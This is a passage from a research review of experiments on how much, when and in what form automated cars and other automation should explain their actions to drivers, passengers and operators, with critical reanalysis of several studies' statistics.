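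The panel did not significantly raise trust either (p = .098), but a study of 24 people could miss a modest effect. There was also no obvious reason for trust to rise, because the automation was equally reliable with and without the panel. Trust depended more clearly on whether the automation took over a task or only suggested doing so.

### Why the reviews disagree

Reviewers have drawn different conclusions from this literature. In a 2020 review of five experiments, Bhaskara and colleagues found early signs that transparency helps people use automation accurately. They also noted a possible increase in workload, based on pupil size in one study.

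Van de Merwe and colleagues searched more widely and found 17 suitable experiments. They saw promising effects on situation awareness and performance, without added mental workload, when people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it. Only two studies found higher workload. In one, people looked at the display for longer at a time. In the other, NASA-TLX scores rose, mainly on the item for physical demand, which the researchers attributed to extra reading.

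Counting results in this way can hide moderate increases in workload, because a study that finds no significant increase is counted as finding no effect. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, average workload was almost five points higher with the added information than without it, but the difference fell just short of significance. A smaller study could easily miss an increase of that size, and some of the 17 studies were very small. The smallest had ten participants.

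The largest review, by Sargent, Walter and Wickens (2023), covers 81 studies. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites it among those showing that transparency can help people use automation more accurately. But Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, describes the review's statistical analysis as only partial.

Rajabiyazdi found 46 eligible experiments and set out to estimate the size of the effect. The method converts each result to Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and then takes a weighted average:

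*average effect = Σ(wᵢ × dᵢ) ÷ Σwᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 ÷ (vᵢ + τ²)*

Here, *vᵢ* is the uncertainty in study *i* due to its limited sample, and *τ²* is how much the true effect varies between studies. More precise studies get more weight, but the difference in weight is smaller when the true effects vary widely.

In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi could include only ten studies in the main comparison, which examined how disclosing one more type of information affects task performance. Rajabiyazdi reports that these studies do not support the conclusion that transparency improves performance on average, though this does not show that it has no effect. Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked whether researchers had left disappointing results unpublished or pooled the results for workload, so the analysis does not directly test the overload claim.

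An average effect may be of limited use to a designer, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten studies have an average effect of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.15, and the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.4. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about −0.04 to 0.64, so the average effect may be zero. The range for the effect in the next system is far wider, from about −0.7 to 1.3, so the same kind of display could help a great deal in one control room and do serious harm in another.

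The reviews contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest, because van de Merwe and colleagues counted benefits across several outcomes, while Rajabiyazdi asked whether one outcome improved on average in a narrower set of studies. Some of the favourable results are also not fully independent of each other, since Gegoff and colleagues belong to a group that has used much the same vehicle task in several studies.

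### What might explain the different results

**Relevance** has the best support, because the fuller displays helped when they gave operators information they already needed. Gegoff and colleagues' students needed to know whether the system had counted every obstacle, and the high-detail display let them see this directly. Mercado's participants needed to know where a plan might fail. Seeing the age of a fog report, however, left operators with a new question and no answer to it.

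The same reasoning applies to automation that designers would prefer to keep silent. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) discusses the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. A faulty sensor led a hidden flight-control function to push the aircraft's nose down, and the pilots had no display showing what it was doing. Skraaning and colleagues contrast this with electronic stability control in cars, which works silently and saves many lives. Drivers rarely need to correct stability control, whereas the pilots urgently needed to know what was moving the nose. Skraaning and colleagues also warn that displaying everything can overload operators and distract them from their main work.

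How information is delivered may matter as much as the amount, but these experiments hardly test it. Operators can read a display when they have a moment, or ignore it. A spoken message or an alert can interrupt them because the machine controls when it arrives. All 17 experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review compared less information with more, so they were not designed to isolate the effect of delivery. RoboLeader's suggestions did arrive as alerts, but every group received them, and only the wording varied.

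The finding that fuller displays seldom raise reported workload therefore can't be applied to a car that talks. But spoken messages aren't necessarily harmful. In the second nuclear experiment, crews reported better situation awareness when spoken feedback covered both what had failed and why. To settle the question, researchers would have to give operators the same sentences on a panel and as interruptions, and measure how well the operators did their other work.

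The medium-detail display added almost six seconds to a correct decision. This delay did little harm when students had a minute to decide, but it could be serious in an emergency. In 2017 Bhaskara noted that no one had yet tested how time pressure affected these benefits, and the later vehicle experiment did not vary its 60-second limit.

Having other tasks to do does not by itself make extra information harmful. RoboLeader's reasons reduced complacency even though participants were also handling messages and watching for threats, and the nuclear crews benefited from component displays while running a plant. Where the information appears may matter more. The crews did better when it was next to the component they were already watching, but did not benefit when it was on separate displays. This fits Wickens's account of competition for focal vision, but the type of automation also changed,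 which could explain the difference instead.

With practice, operators can read a familiar display faster, but they may also know the machine well enough to need the display less. Twelve of the 17 experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review used people with no expertise in the job. More recent work has included professionals. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 34 ship navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system.

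Operators who are experts in their job can still be new to a display. Vogl and colleagues' aviators averaged almost 2,600 flying hours, but they used the new panel for only 20 minutes of testing after a short training session. Gegoff and colleagues' students finished in two and a half hours. Neither experiment could show whether operators would still read the extra information after several months or would have learned to ignore it.

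## How much should an automated car put into one message?

Drivers often have less time to take in a message than operators at a control display do. The car could report its action, the reason for it, the danger it foresees, or several of these at once.

### "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"

Later researchers keep returning to an experiment at Stanford University that compared actions with reasons. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, had 64 students drive a simulator built from half a Ford Mustang through 12 kilometres of city, suburb and motorway. The students did the driving, but the car braked by itself when something such as a jaywalker suddenly appeared in the road. What they heard about a second before it braked depended on their group:

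- the action: "Car is braking"
- the reason: "Obstacle ahead"
- both: "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"
- no message

This two-by-two design varies whether the message states the action and whether it gives the reason. It can show whether the effect of giving a reason depends on whether the driver also hears the action.

Giving the reason made a difference only when the message also gave the action. Students who heard only the action went over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, more than any other group. Those who heard both the action and the reason did so 1.06 times, the fewest. Koo and colleagues think that "Car is braking" on its own leaves drivers wondering why and suggests that the car is in charge, so they take less care even with the steering.

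Drivers who heard both parts also felt the worst, while those who heard only the reason felt the best. Yet giving a reason improved drivers' opinion of the car, which Koo and colleagues measured by asking how well words such as "intelligent" and "reliable" described it.

### Was the full message too much?

Koo and colleagues suggest that drivers who heard both parts had to work out which to deal with first, and conclude that too much information overwhelms the driver, but they did not measure workload. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) nevertheless cites the experiment as showing that the full message produced the greatest workload.

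The full message was also longer, which could be why drivers disliked it. At 2.5 words a second, "Obstacle ahead" takes less than a second, so the driver hears it all before the car brakes. "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes almost three seconds, so the car is already braking when the driver hears the reason. Starting the full message two seconds earlier would show whether drivers disliked its content or its late finish.

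The score for feeling combines ratings of anxiety, annoyance and frustration, so we can't tell from it whether the message irritated drivers or alarmed them about the obstacle. The printed averages also don't match the paper's description of the score. Koo and colleagues say they averaged ratings from 1 to 10 and reversed them so that a higher score meant a better feeling, but they print 15.57 for the drivers who felt worst and 11.75 for those who felt best. Both numbers are impossible on that scale, and they are in the wrong order.

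These figures are most likely sums of the three ratings, without the reversal. If so, drivers rated their bad feelings at 5.2 out of 10 on average with the full message and 3.9 with the reason alone, which sounds more like moderate irritation than overload. The paper reports a p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if the messages made no difference) below .001, but the test statistic beside it, F(1, 60) = 5.90, corresponds to a p-value of about .02.

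The driving result is uncertain too. The simulator recorded six measures: collisions, speeding, missed traffic lights, missed stop signs, road-edge excursions and driving time. Only the excursions differed. If the messages had no effect and the measures were independent, at least one of six would still pass the usual 5% threshold about 26% of the time:

*1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26*

A common correction for six tests lowers the threshold to about .008, and the result for excursions, at about .011, narrowly misses it. But the gap between 2.81 and 1.06 is large, about 1.3 standard deviations, so the experiment is worth repeating with more than 16 students per group. Koo and colleagues also do not report a direct test of the full message against silence, the comparison a designer most needs.

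Later research has found some support for giving reasons rather than only stating actions. Dixon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Authoritative Control Interventions in Automated Driving*, studied a simulated car that could block the driver's controls or take them away. The 46 participants read text messages after each intervention. They understood the car better, trusted it more and relied on it more appropriately when the text explained why the car had stepped in than when it explained who now had control. But their judgement of the car's behaviour depended mainly on the driving situation and only slightly on the wording.

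### Adding an interpretation and a risk

"Obstacle ahead" is about as short as a reason can be. Avetisyan and colleagues tested what happens when a car adds to it. They recruited 340 American drivers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them six short videos in which an automated car did something puzzling. In one, the car stopped abruptly and waited until a pedestrian crossed from behind a bus. The explanation came in three lengths:

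| Level | What the car displayed |
|---|---|
| 1 | "Running pedestrian detected" |
| 2 | Level 1, plus "Pedestrian has an intention to cross the street" |
| 3 | Levels 1 and 2, plus "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian" |

Some groups only read the text, others also heard a synthetic voice speak it, and a control group got no explanation. The three levels follow Endsley's perceiving, understanding and foreseeing, but they don't match the SAT levels because they describe the road rather than the car's plan. All three count as reasons in the terms of the Stanford experiment.

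Trust was highest at level 2, and so was the workload people reported. Level 3 was about as demanding as no explanation, so workload did not simply grow with the amount of text. The students who chose between uncrewed vehicles also found a partial explanation the most demanding.

Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that people at level 2 were actively working out what the explanation meant, which would fit with level 3 having done that work for them. The researchers also suspect that the design of the experiment played a part. The lower trust at level 3 may have had little to do with the message's length. A 90% risk of hitting a pedestrian is frightening to read, and a forecast of the same length, such as "will stop two metres before the pedestrian", might have raised trust instead.

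These effects were small. The level of explanation accounted for about 3% of the variation in trust and 2% of the variation in workload. Whether people got any explanation mattered much more. All three levels, from the shortest text to the longest, clearly improved viewers' answers to questions about the traffic, but the levels did not differ reliably from one another. The viewers had nothing else to do and no car to control, so the experiment could not show whether the longer texts would distract a driver.

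### Speech, text and projection

None of these experiments gave drivers the same message in all three formats (speech, text and a windshield display), so comparing the formats means combining results from different experiments.

In the online experiment, the voice always accompanied the text. Adding it made no difference to trust and slightly improved people's awareness of the traffic. Satisfaction clearly differed only at level 3, where people preferred to have the long text read to them as well. The effect on workload is harder to judge because Avetisyan and colleagues dropped the question about listening effort for people who only read, so the two groups' averages cover different questions.

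Kaufman, Costa and Kimani (2024), in *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving on driving performance, cognitive load*, compared speech with projection more directly. Their simulator had a full car cabin that moved, and a computer drove it round a race track while 41 people watched. These were experienced road drivers who had never raced. The computer acted as a coach and explained how to follow the racing line, the path that lets a car keep the most speed through the bends. One group got no explanations, and the others got:

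- spoken instructions, such as "Move the car to the left edge of the track"
- spoken instructions with spoken reasons, such as that moving left widens the next turn
- a green line projected on the track in place of the instructions, with the same spoken reasons

Everyone drove before and after about eight minutes of coaching. Compared with the control group, which only watched, people who heard the instructions alone moved closer to the racing line, but their top speed and acceleration improved less. People who saw the line and heard the reasons also moved closer without losing speed. People who heard both the instructions and the reasons did not improve significantly more than the control group.

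In interviews, members of that all-speech group described the amount of information with words such as "overwhelming", even though the coach never spoke an instruction and a reason at the same time. The group with the projected line made no such complaint. Average workload was also higher with everything spoken (14.2) than with the line (11.9), but the difference was not significant. With ten or eleven people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference. Kaufman and colleagues also compared each coached group's driving only with the control group's, so they did not establish that the projected line taught people better than speech.

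Their explanation is still persuasive. A listener told to "move to the left edge" has to work out where that is on the road ahead, whereas a line on the track shows the exact place. This fits Wickens's distinction between verbal and spatial information.

The learners were only watching when they received the explanations, so they had more attention to spare than a driver would. *What and When to Explain?* moved from the simulator to cars on real roads, using mixed reality to overlay computer graphics on the real scene. It reports that showing passengers what the car had detected improved trust, perceived safety and situation awareness without adding mental burden, even when the display gave no reasons. Once people on board know what the car has detected, they can often see the reason for themselves. But when a van hides a crossing, highlighting the van does not explain why the car is slowing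 down.

A designer could reasonably start by marking a hazard's position on the windshield and adding a short spoken reason when the cause is out of sight. No experiment here tested that combination on people while they were driving.

### More detail for people who only ride

Passengers tend to like detailed explanations. In *Balancing transparency and control*, Peintner, Manger and colleagues (2025) took 44 people on virtual-reality rides in a Level 4 car with no explanations or with explanations of low, medium or high detail. More detail improved their experience of the ride, their acceptance of the car and their satisfaction with the explanations. It also reduced their wish to take over and made them feel more in control, although this feeling was unrelated to how much control they actually had.

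Peintner and colleagues call this an illusion of control. It may be harmless or even welcome in a Level 4 car, but a Level 2 driver who felt the same way might stop checking the road. The experiment did not test this, but the possibility is a reason not to copy a display that passengers like into a car that the driver must supervise. Peintner and colleagues advise designers to avoid overload by choosing a balanced level of detail, but that level can't be determined from the ratings they report, which improved with more detail.

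Other findings on passengers are more mixed. In *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023), vague and specific spoken explanations made passengers feel about equally safe, but only the specific ones affected their wish to take control. Detail may reassure passengers when it matches what they see and worry them when it doesn't. That would also fit Omeiza and colleagues' finding that passengers grew anxious when specific explanations exposed the car's recognition errors.

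Someone who cannot see the road has more to gain from a full message. Colley, Aescht and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, showed videos of a ride to 35 people, 12 of them with visual impairments. The sparsest messages gave only safety information. Medium ones added what the car was doing and how the journey was going, and the fullest also described landmarks and the surroundings at the destination. One of the fullest messages listed a meadow, a parked truck, another car, a bin and some benches, then told the passenger which side was safe to get out on.

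Trust and user experience improved up to the medium version and then levelled off. People with visual impairments often preferred the medium version to the fullest one, even though the designers had added the extra descriptions for them. The fuller versions also contained more messages, so we cannot tell from the levelling off how long any one message should be. A blind passenger may need a description of the kerb on arrival but can more easily do without a remark about a statue on the way.

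### When drivers dislike what helps them

A recent experiment in Shenzhen found a conflict similar to the one in the Stanford experiment, this time with text. That makes it less likely that the bad feelings in the Stanford experiment were a quirk of one odd questionnaire score. Huang, Wu and Zhang (2025), in *Designing Transparency for Automated Driving*, put 54 people, mostly students, in a simulated automated car whose interior light turned from green to yellow to red as the system became less certain. Half of them also saw a short reason when the light was red, such as "Dense fog area, visibility too low". Participants worked on a number puzzle, and twice during the drive the car prompted them to take over within three seconds.

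Those who saw the reason took over faster and kept a longer time to collision (the time left before a crash if neither vehicle changed course), but they held their lane less steadily. They also found the car less useful and were less willing to accept it than people who had only the light. Their reported workload and trust did not differ significantly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the text seemed redundant because the light had already shown the uncertainty.

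The text may have helped by warning drivers early, whatever it contained. It appeared with the red light, before the car asked drivers to take over, and some took over before that request. A message that only read "Be ready" would test this. The reported p-values may also overstate the evidence. With 54 people in six groups, the usual analysis of one questionnaire score per person leaves 48 degrees of freedom, but Huang and colleagues report 96, so they may have counted each person more than once.

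Only three of these experiments measured how people drove. The table shows what changed when the car or coach added a reason to the information it already gave.

| | Driving | Workload | Trust | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koo and colleagues: reason added to "Car is braking" | Fewer road-edge excursions | Not measured | Better opinion of the car | Worse feelings |
| Kaufman and colleagues: spoken reasons added to spoken instructions | No clear gain in position; speed no longer suffered | Almost the same (14.0 and 14.2) | No difference | Complaints of too much information |
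| Huang and colleagues: text reason added to a coloured light | Faster takeover and more time to collision, but less steady steering | No significant difference | No significant difference | Lower acceptance and usefulness |

The added reason drew complaints or lower ratings in all three, without a measured rise in workload or fall in trust. This looks more like annoyance than overload or distrust, though a questionnaire at the end of a drive can miss a few seconds of overload. The unsteady steering in Shenzhen is the best sign that the added reason made driving worse. It may have come from divided attention, or simply from drivers steering sooner and harder to avoid the stopped car.

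Drivers hear or read every message but rarely know which one kept them on the road, so a rating taken after the drive reflects their irritation much better than the benefit. Convoy operators in the RoboLeader experiment similarly gave a low usability rating to the message that helped them most.

A designer still can't ignore what drivers like. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full message prevents 60% of a certain kind of error but irritates half of all drivers into switching it off. It then prevents 30% of those errors overall. A shorter message that prevents only 40%, but that 90% of drivers leave on, prevents 36%. The experiments don't show how many drivers would leave each message on, because participants could not switch the messages off.

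Drivers can also like the information that makes them safer. In the racing experiment, nearly everyone who did not have the projected line wanted something like it, and those who had it improved their position without losing speed. In the Stanford experiment, "Obstacle ahead" was the best-liked message, and Koo and colleagues propose keeping it for ordinary situations and using the full sentence only in dangerous ones. They did not test this, and it would give drivers the longest message when they have the least time. They also suggest teaching drivers beforehand that "Obstacle ahead" means the car is about to brake. The two words would then convey both the action and the reason, and finish before the braking starts.

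## Should the car speak before or after it acts?

In the Stanford experiment, every message started about a second before the car braked, so drivers heard part of the longest one while it was braking. A car could also speak several seconds earlier, or act first and explain afterwards.

### Seven seconds before, or one second after

In *Look who's talking now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) at the University of Michigan compared these options in a simulator built around a Nissan Versa. Thirty-two people each took four drives of 6 to 8 minutes in a simulated Level 4 car. They could not take back control after switching on the automation, so they were effectively passengers for most of the experiment. On each drive, the car responded to three unexpected events. One involved another road user, one involved a police car, and one required a change of route.

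| Drive | When the car spoke | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Never | None |
| Early | 7 seconds before acting | "Rerouting, traffic reported ahead." |
| Late | Within 1 second after acting | "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes." |
| Permission | Before acting, with 7 seconds between the reason and a request for approval | "Vehicle with hazard lights ahead, slow down?" |

Du and colleagues expected messages given before the car acts to win more trust than messages given afterward, because people tend to trust others more when they can predict what they will do. Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, gave an everyday example in *Are you ready to trust a self-driving car?* (Thomas-Michigan, 2019). Someone who phones ahead to say they are running late loses less trust than someone who turns up late with an excuse, and may even gain some.

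People trusted the car most after the drive with early messages, significantly more than after the drives with silence (p = .013), late messages (p = .018) or requests for permission (p = .04). But when Du and colleagues averaged the early and late drives, trust was not significantly higher than with silence (p = .48), so giving a reason was not enough to raise trust.

The gain in trust from early messages was probably small. *Explanations and Expectations* (Haspiel, Du and colleagues, 2018) reported a pilot with eight people, whose trust averaged 5.9 out of 7 with early messages and 5.6 on each of the other drives. None of the differences were statistically significant, but they give a rough idea of the gain's size.

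Neither workload (p = .09) nor anxiety differed reliably between the drives in the full experiment. Workload averaged only 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 20, so an early message had little room to reduce it. We also can't learn much about overload from this result, because even on the drives with messages, the car explained only three events, one to two minutes apart, and nobody was driving, reading or watching for faults.

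Du and colleagues balanced the types of event across the drives, but their comparison of early and late messages is flawed because each timing always came with its own three events. With early messages, people met an oversized vehicle, a traffic jam and an approaching police car. With late messages, they met a truck that had stopped abruptly, a police car on the shoulder and a road hazard. Watching the car swerve round a stopped truck may affect trust whatever the car says about it. Rotating the same events through all four drives would have separated the effect of timing from the effect of the events.

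The trust questionnaire may also have favoured early messages. One of its seven questions asked how well people could predict the car's behaviour from moment to moment, which announcements help with. Predictability is a reasonable part of trust, but a car that announces a bad decision seven seconds ahead is also predictable. The simulated car made no bad decisions and never asked anyone to take over, so the experiment shows that early messages can raise trust in a car that works, but not whether they would help people trust a faulty car less.

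### Alerts before braking and reasons after a takeover

The Michigan group thought its result could reconcile earlier experiments. One of these, *Understanding driver responses to voice alerts of autonomous car operations* (Koo, Shin and colleagues, 2016), tested a simulated car that braked by itself and told the driver beforehand. According to Du and colleagues' summary, drivers who heard why the car was about to brake were less anxious and more alert than drivers who heard nothing. They also felt more in control and liked the car better.

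That experiment compared an early alert with silence, so it can't show that a late alert would have done worse. Anxiety dropped there but not in the Michigan experiment, perhaps because the drivers had different roles. The people in the 2016 experiment were driving when the car braked on its own, and an unexplained intervention is more alarming to someone who is driving than to someone who has already handed over control.

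Du and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2018), in which 40 people took over from a simulated car three times. After each takeover request, half of them learned the reason for it. They felt they understood the system and the takeovers better than the other half did, but they didn't trust the car more. Their trust even fell after a takeover caused by roadworks.

Du and colleagues say trust didn't rise because the explanation came late, but its content could equally be the reason. "Traffic reported ahead" justifies a sensible decision, whereas the reason for a takeover request reveals something the car can't handle. Drivers who learn that the automation can't handle roadworks should perhaps trust it less near them.

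*Timing Matters* (Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Körber and colleagues as evidence that delaying an explanation until 14 seconds after a takeover request can improve situation awareness. But the experiment compared giving an explanation with giving none, and did not compare late explanations with early ones. Participants also rated their own understanding, which is different from noticing more on the road.

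### Asking permission

Du and colleagues found that people rated a car that asked before acting as less intelligent than one that announced its action and went ahead (p = .041). They had expected people to place the most trust in the car that asked, which gives the person the most control. Du and colleagues suggest that people took the question as a sign that the car could not decide for itself.

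The wording of the questions makes this more likely. One was "Unclear lane lines, reroute?", which revealed a weakness not found in any other message in the experiment. Another asked whether to pull over for an approaching emergency vehicle, which a competent driver would not need to ask. Judging each situation in a few seconds may also have been tiresome. In the pilot, average workload was highest when the car asked permission, although the full experiment found no significant increase.

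At the end of the session, people also ranked the four drives by trust. Asking permission ranked about as high as the early message and higher than silence or late messages. Du and colleagues think people may have defined trust differently from the questionnaire. The instructions may matter too, because people were told to rank the drives by how the car had given them information, and someone could like being consulted but still think less of the car for having to ask.

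An experiment in Japan found a clearer advantage for asking. In *Changing Lanes with Conditional Driving Automation*, Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024) put 40 drivers in a simulator where the automated car came up behind traffic moving at 20 km/h, while cars in the next lane passed at 60 km/h. One version of the car offered to overtake and did so only if the driver pressed a button within six seconds. Another overtook after six seconds unless the driver pressed the button to stop it.

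Drivers trusted and accepted the first version more, which Muslim and colleagues attribute to the chance to check the next lane before the car moved. But drivers preferred two other versions to both of these, one that stayed behind the slow traffic and one that advised them to overtake manually. Neither required the driver to approve or veto an automatic lane change.

The two experiments are compatible because they compare asking permission with different things. The Michigan passengers compared a car that asked with one that had already made a sensible choice. The Japanese drivers compared asking with a countdown, for an optional manoeuvre that they could check themselves. Asking probably makes most sense for manoeuvres like that.

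If a driver is reading and misses the message, the car stays in the slow lane with the first Japanese design but changes lanes with the second. If the manoeuvre's safety depends partly on the driver checking the next lane, the car should not treat silence as approval. But it should make an emergency stop without waiting for an answer, because the delay could cause a crash.

People may also differ in how they react when the car asks permission. In *Cross-Cultural Investigation of the Effects of Explanations on Drivers' Trust* (Robert, Du and Yang, 2022), 118 people from different cultural backgrounds watched online videos of the four Michigan conditions. Those from higher-context cultures, where people rely more on the situation and less on explicit words to convey meaning, trusted and liked the car more than the others did, but only when it gave explanations. The gap was widest when the car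 asked permission. The viewers faced no risk and had nothing to decide, so the study is better evidence about first impressions than about how drivers would answer on the road.

### Notice before a handover

A passenger can ignore an early message, but a Level 3 driver about to take over has to put something down, look up and work out what is happening. Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, tested whether spoken notice helps drivers do this. Their 23 participants, all in their twenties, played a number game on a tablet while a simulated car drove towards a construction zone. In all four versions, a beep 15 seconds before the zone told them to take over. In the versions with advance notice, the car also spoke 15 seconds before the beep.

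The plain notice was an instruction to watch the road and a warning that a handover request would come in 15 seconds. The reason described another vehicle driving dangerously, such as a red car that had changed lanes three times in ten seconds and whose driver might be ill or drunk.

| What people heard | Average rank (1 is best) | Time pressure (0–20) |
|---|---|---|
| Beep only | 3.61 | 6.57 |
| Beep, then the reason | 2.83 | 5.53 |
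| Notice, then the beep | 1.87 | 2.48 |
| Notice with the reason, then the beep | 1.70 | 5.35 |

Nobody ranked the beep alone first, and 16 people ranked it last. People reliably ranked both versions with early notice above the versions without it, but did not reliably prefer one early-notice version to the other. Only time pressure differed significantly on the workload questionnaire, and trust did not differ.

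The reason in the red car example has 35 words, which take about 14 seconds to say at 2.5 words a second. A shorter version such as "Erratic driver ahead" would take little more than a second. When the reason followed the beep, it filled nearly all the time people had to take over, and one participant said "I forgot because the explanation distracted me." When it came early, it filled most of the gap before the beep. This may be why time pressure was so much lower with the plain notice, and why eight people complained that the combined version took too long or gave too much information.

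The pandemic stopped the experiment at 23 people instead of the planned 48, and each person tried each version only once. Wiehr and colleagues concentrated on preferences and reported no takeover times or steering data. People clearly wanted advance notice, but the experiment doesn't show whether it made their takeovers safer.

### Too late and too early

The shortest useful lead time depends on what the person has to do:

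*minimum lead time = time to hear the message + time to understand it + time to respond*

"Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." takes about 2.4 seconds to say. If the car starts speaking seven seconds before it acts, a passenger has over four seconds left, which is plenty of time to look up and brace. A driver who must take over needs much longer. Wiehr and colleagues cite earlier findings that drivers need 3 to 4 seconds to look at the road, 7 to 8 to get their hands and feet in place and confirm the takeover, and 12 to 15 to first glance at the mirror and instruments. In another experiment they cite, drivers took around 40 seconds to regain stable control.

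Drivers can start sooner than this, which makes short lead times look better than they are. Across 25 studies of urgent takeovers, drivers had 6.4 seconds on average and reacted in about 3. But in one study, drivers given five seconds instead of seven reacted faster and took over less well. Researchers who had studied calm takeovers also cautioned against using lead times from emergency experiments, such as seven seconds, for routine handovers, because drivers who feel rushed may swerve or brake hard (reported in Claims Journal, 2017).

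Work from 2025 and 2026 concerns much shorter times. Bairy and colleagues had 17 people play a computer game in which a colour word told them which coins to collect. Players took 2.58 seconds on average to act on the word, and Bairy and colleagues propose three seconds as the minimum lead time for a simple instruction.

An average response time is a poor basis for a minimum lead time, because many responses take longer. If response times had a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds (an invented figure), about 30% of responses would miss a three-second limit. The game also never varied how early the word appeared, so it measured how long people took to respond rather than which lead time worked best.

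In *Guiding drivers' attention to the right place at the right time*, Arabian, Goodridge and colleagues (2026) varied the lead time, but only by fractions of a second. Their 48 drivers supervised a simulated Level 2 car on a motorway. The screens went grey, and when the road reappeared, a stationary vehicle blocked the car's lane and a truck blocked one of the lanes beside it. Drivers had three seconds to steer into the free lane. They heard "left", "right" or "look" either as the road reappeared or up to 0.6 seconds earlier.

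With a longer gap, drivers looked at the wing mirrors sooner and detected the hazard faster. Arabian and colleagues' explanation is that sight tends to dominate when a sound and an image arrive together, so people partly miss the sound. The longer gaps also gave drivers a head start, which could account for some of the gain. On a real road the scene doesn't go grey, and the car would have to detect the hazard before the driver could see it.

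Speaking too early causes other problems. In 30 seconds a car travels about 420 metres at 50 km/h and a kilometre at 120 km/h, so a driver warned 30 seconds ahead may look for the cause of the message and find nothing. The driver then has to remember the message until it makes sense. A longer lead also makes it more likely that traffic will change and the car will drop the plan it announced.

If the chance of a change is *c* in each second and the lead time is *t* seconds, then:

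*share of announcements that come true = (1 − c)ᵗ*

The table uses invented values of 2% a second for braking in city traffic and 0.1% for a planned motorway exit.

| Lead time | City braking | Motorway exit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 94% | 99.7% |
| 7 seconds | 87% | 99.3% |
| 15 seconds | 74% | 98.5% |
| 30 seconds | 55% | 97% |

With these numbers, a car that announced braking 30 seconds ahead in the city would be wrong almost half the time. Drivers would see those messages as false alarms, even if the car was right to change its plan, and this may cause a cry-wolf effect. A motorway exit announced 30 seconds ahead would almost always happen. A single lead time for all messages is therefore a poor choice.

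Simulators hide this problem because the experimenter decides in advance what will happen. The Michigan car could announce a police car seven seconds ahead because the event was scripted. Robert told Thomas-Michigan that real cars would need better information about roads and traffic to give such explanations. Maps and messages between cars could supply some of it, but Wiehr and colleagues call it unrealistic to predict half a minute ahead that someone nearby will run a red light.

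The car can give notice of foreseeable events in stages. *When there is no rush to take over* describes a simulator experiment with 32 people on freeway exits, where the request to take over came either all at once or as information, then a warning, then a command. Van der Heiden, Iqbal and Janssen (2017) tested a simpler approach, playing sounds well before the request while drivers used their phones. Wiehr and colleagues cite evidence that such early alerts lead people to look at the road more before the handover and to stop their other task sooner. An early stage can be short and vague because a later one will supply the details, but each stage adds a message for the driver.

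If a message doesn't need an immediate response, the car can also hold it until the person pauses in their own task, an approach *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) tested with passengers. The car has less freedom in timing takeover requests, since regulators set some of their lead times. When a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the car has to brake at once, so it can only explain during or after braking. That explanation may help the driver understand what happened, but it comes too late to help them prepare.

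## Should an automated car announce every event?

A car can time each message well and still give too many. The simulated car in Michigan explained only three events per drive, but a car crossing a city may yield to pedestrians, slow for traffic and revise its arrival time dozens of times. It could announce every event as it happens, save some for later, or leave some out.

### A car that chooses when to speak

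Hamid and colleagues compared these options in their *When2Talk* experiment, published in September 2026. In virtual reality, 41 participants sat in the passenger seat of a fully automated car. Each rode in two versions of the car and met the same six kinds of event in both, 12 events in all. One version announced every event as soon as it began. The selective version announced one event immediately and two after a 20-second delay, and said nothing about the other three. Both versions used the same recordings, so they differed only in the number and timing of messages.

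During the rides, passengers watched the road, did a phone counting task with regular advertisement breaks, or watched a video on the phone. The ride paused after each event so they could rate, from 1 to 7, what the car had done. In each pair of ratings below, the first is for the car that always spoke and the second is for the selective car.

| Event and passenger's activity | Selective car | Interruption | Appropriateness | Trust | Usefulness |
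|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency vehicle, counting task | Spoke at once | 1.90, 2.46 | 6.05, 6.07 | 5.88, 5.56 | 5.88, 5.93 |
| Later arrival time, counting task | Waited | 4.02, 2.56 | 4.17, 5.20 | 4.44, 4.88 | 3.98, 4.22 |
| Blocked drop-off point, video | Waited | 4.34, 2.51 | 4.05, 5.00 | 4.73, 5.00 | 5.10, 4.78 |
| Pedestrian crossing, watching the road | Silent | 3.68, 1.49 | 4.66, 4.46 | 5.29, 4.63 | 4.71, 2.39 |
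| Work zone, watching the road | Silent | 3.90, 1.63 | 4.37, 4.61 | 5.05, 4.71 | 3.85, 2.51 |
| Slight slowdown, video | Silent | 4.39, 2.20 | 3.68, 5.20 | 4.29, 4.98 | 3.56, 2.44 |

Averaged over the six events, selective speech cut perceived interruption from 3.71 to 2.14 and raised appropriateness from 4.50 to 5.09. Trust was almost identical (4.95 and 4.96), and usefulness fell from 4.51 to 3.71.

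The two cars treated the emergency vehicle the same way, yet passengers rated the selective car's message about half a point more interrupting. A message may stand out more from a car that is usually quiet, or the difference may be chance. Either way, it is a reason not to read much into half-point differences elsewhere in the table.

Hamid and colleagues chose the selective car's six responses before they recruited anyone, and tied each response to one event and one activity. The experiment therefore tests only those choices, and can't show, for example, how passengers would have rated a delayed message about the pedestrian.

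### What delay did

Delaying the messages about two events lowered their average interruption rating from 4.2 to 2.5, while their usefulness rating stayed at 4.5. Passengers also found the delayed messages clearly more appropriate.

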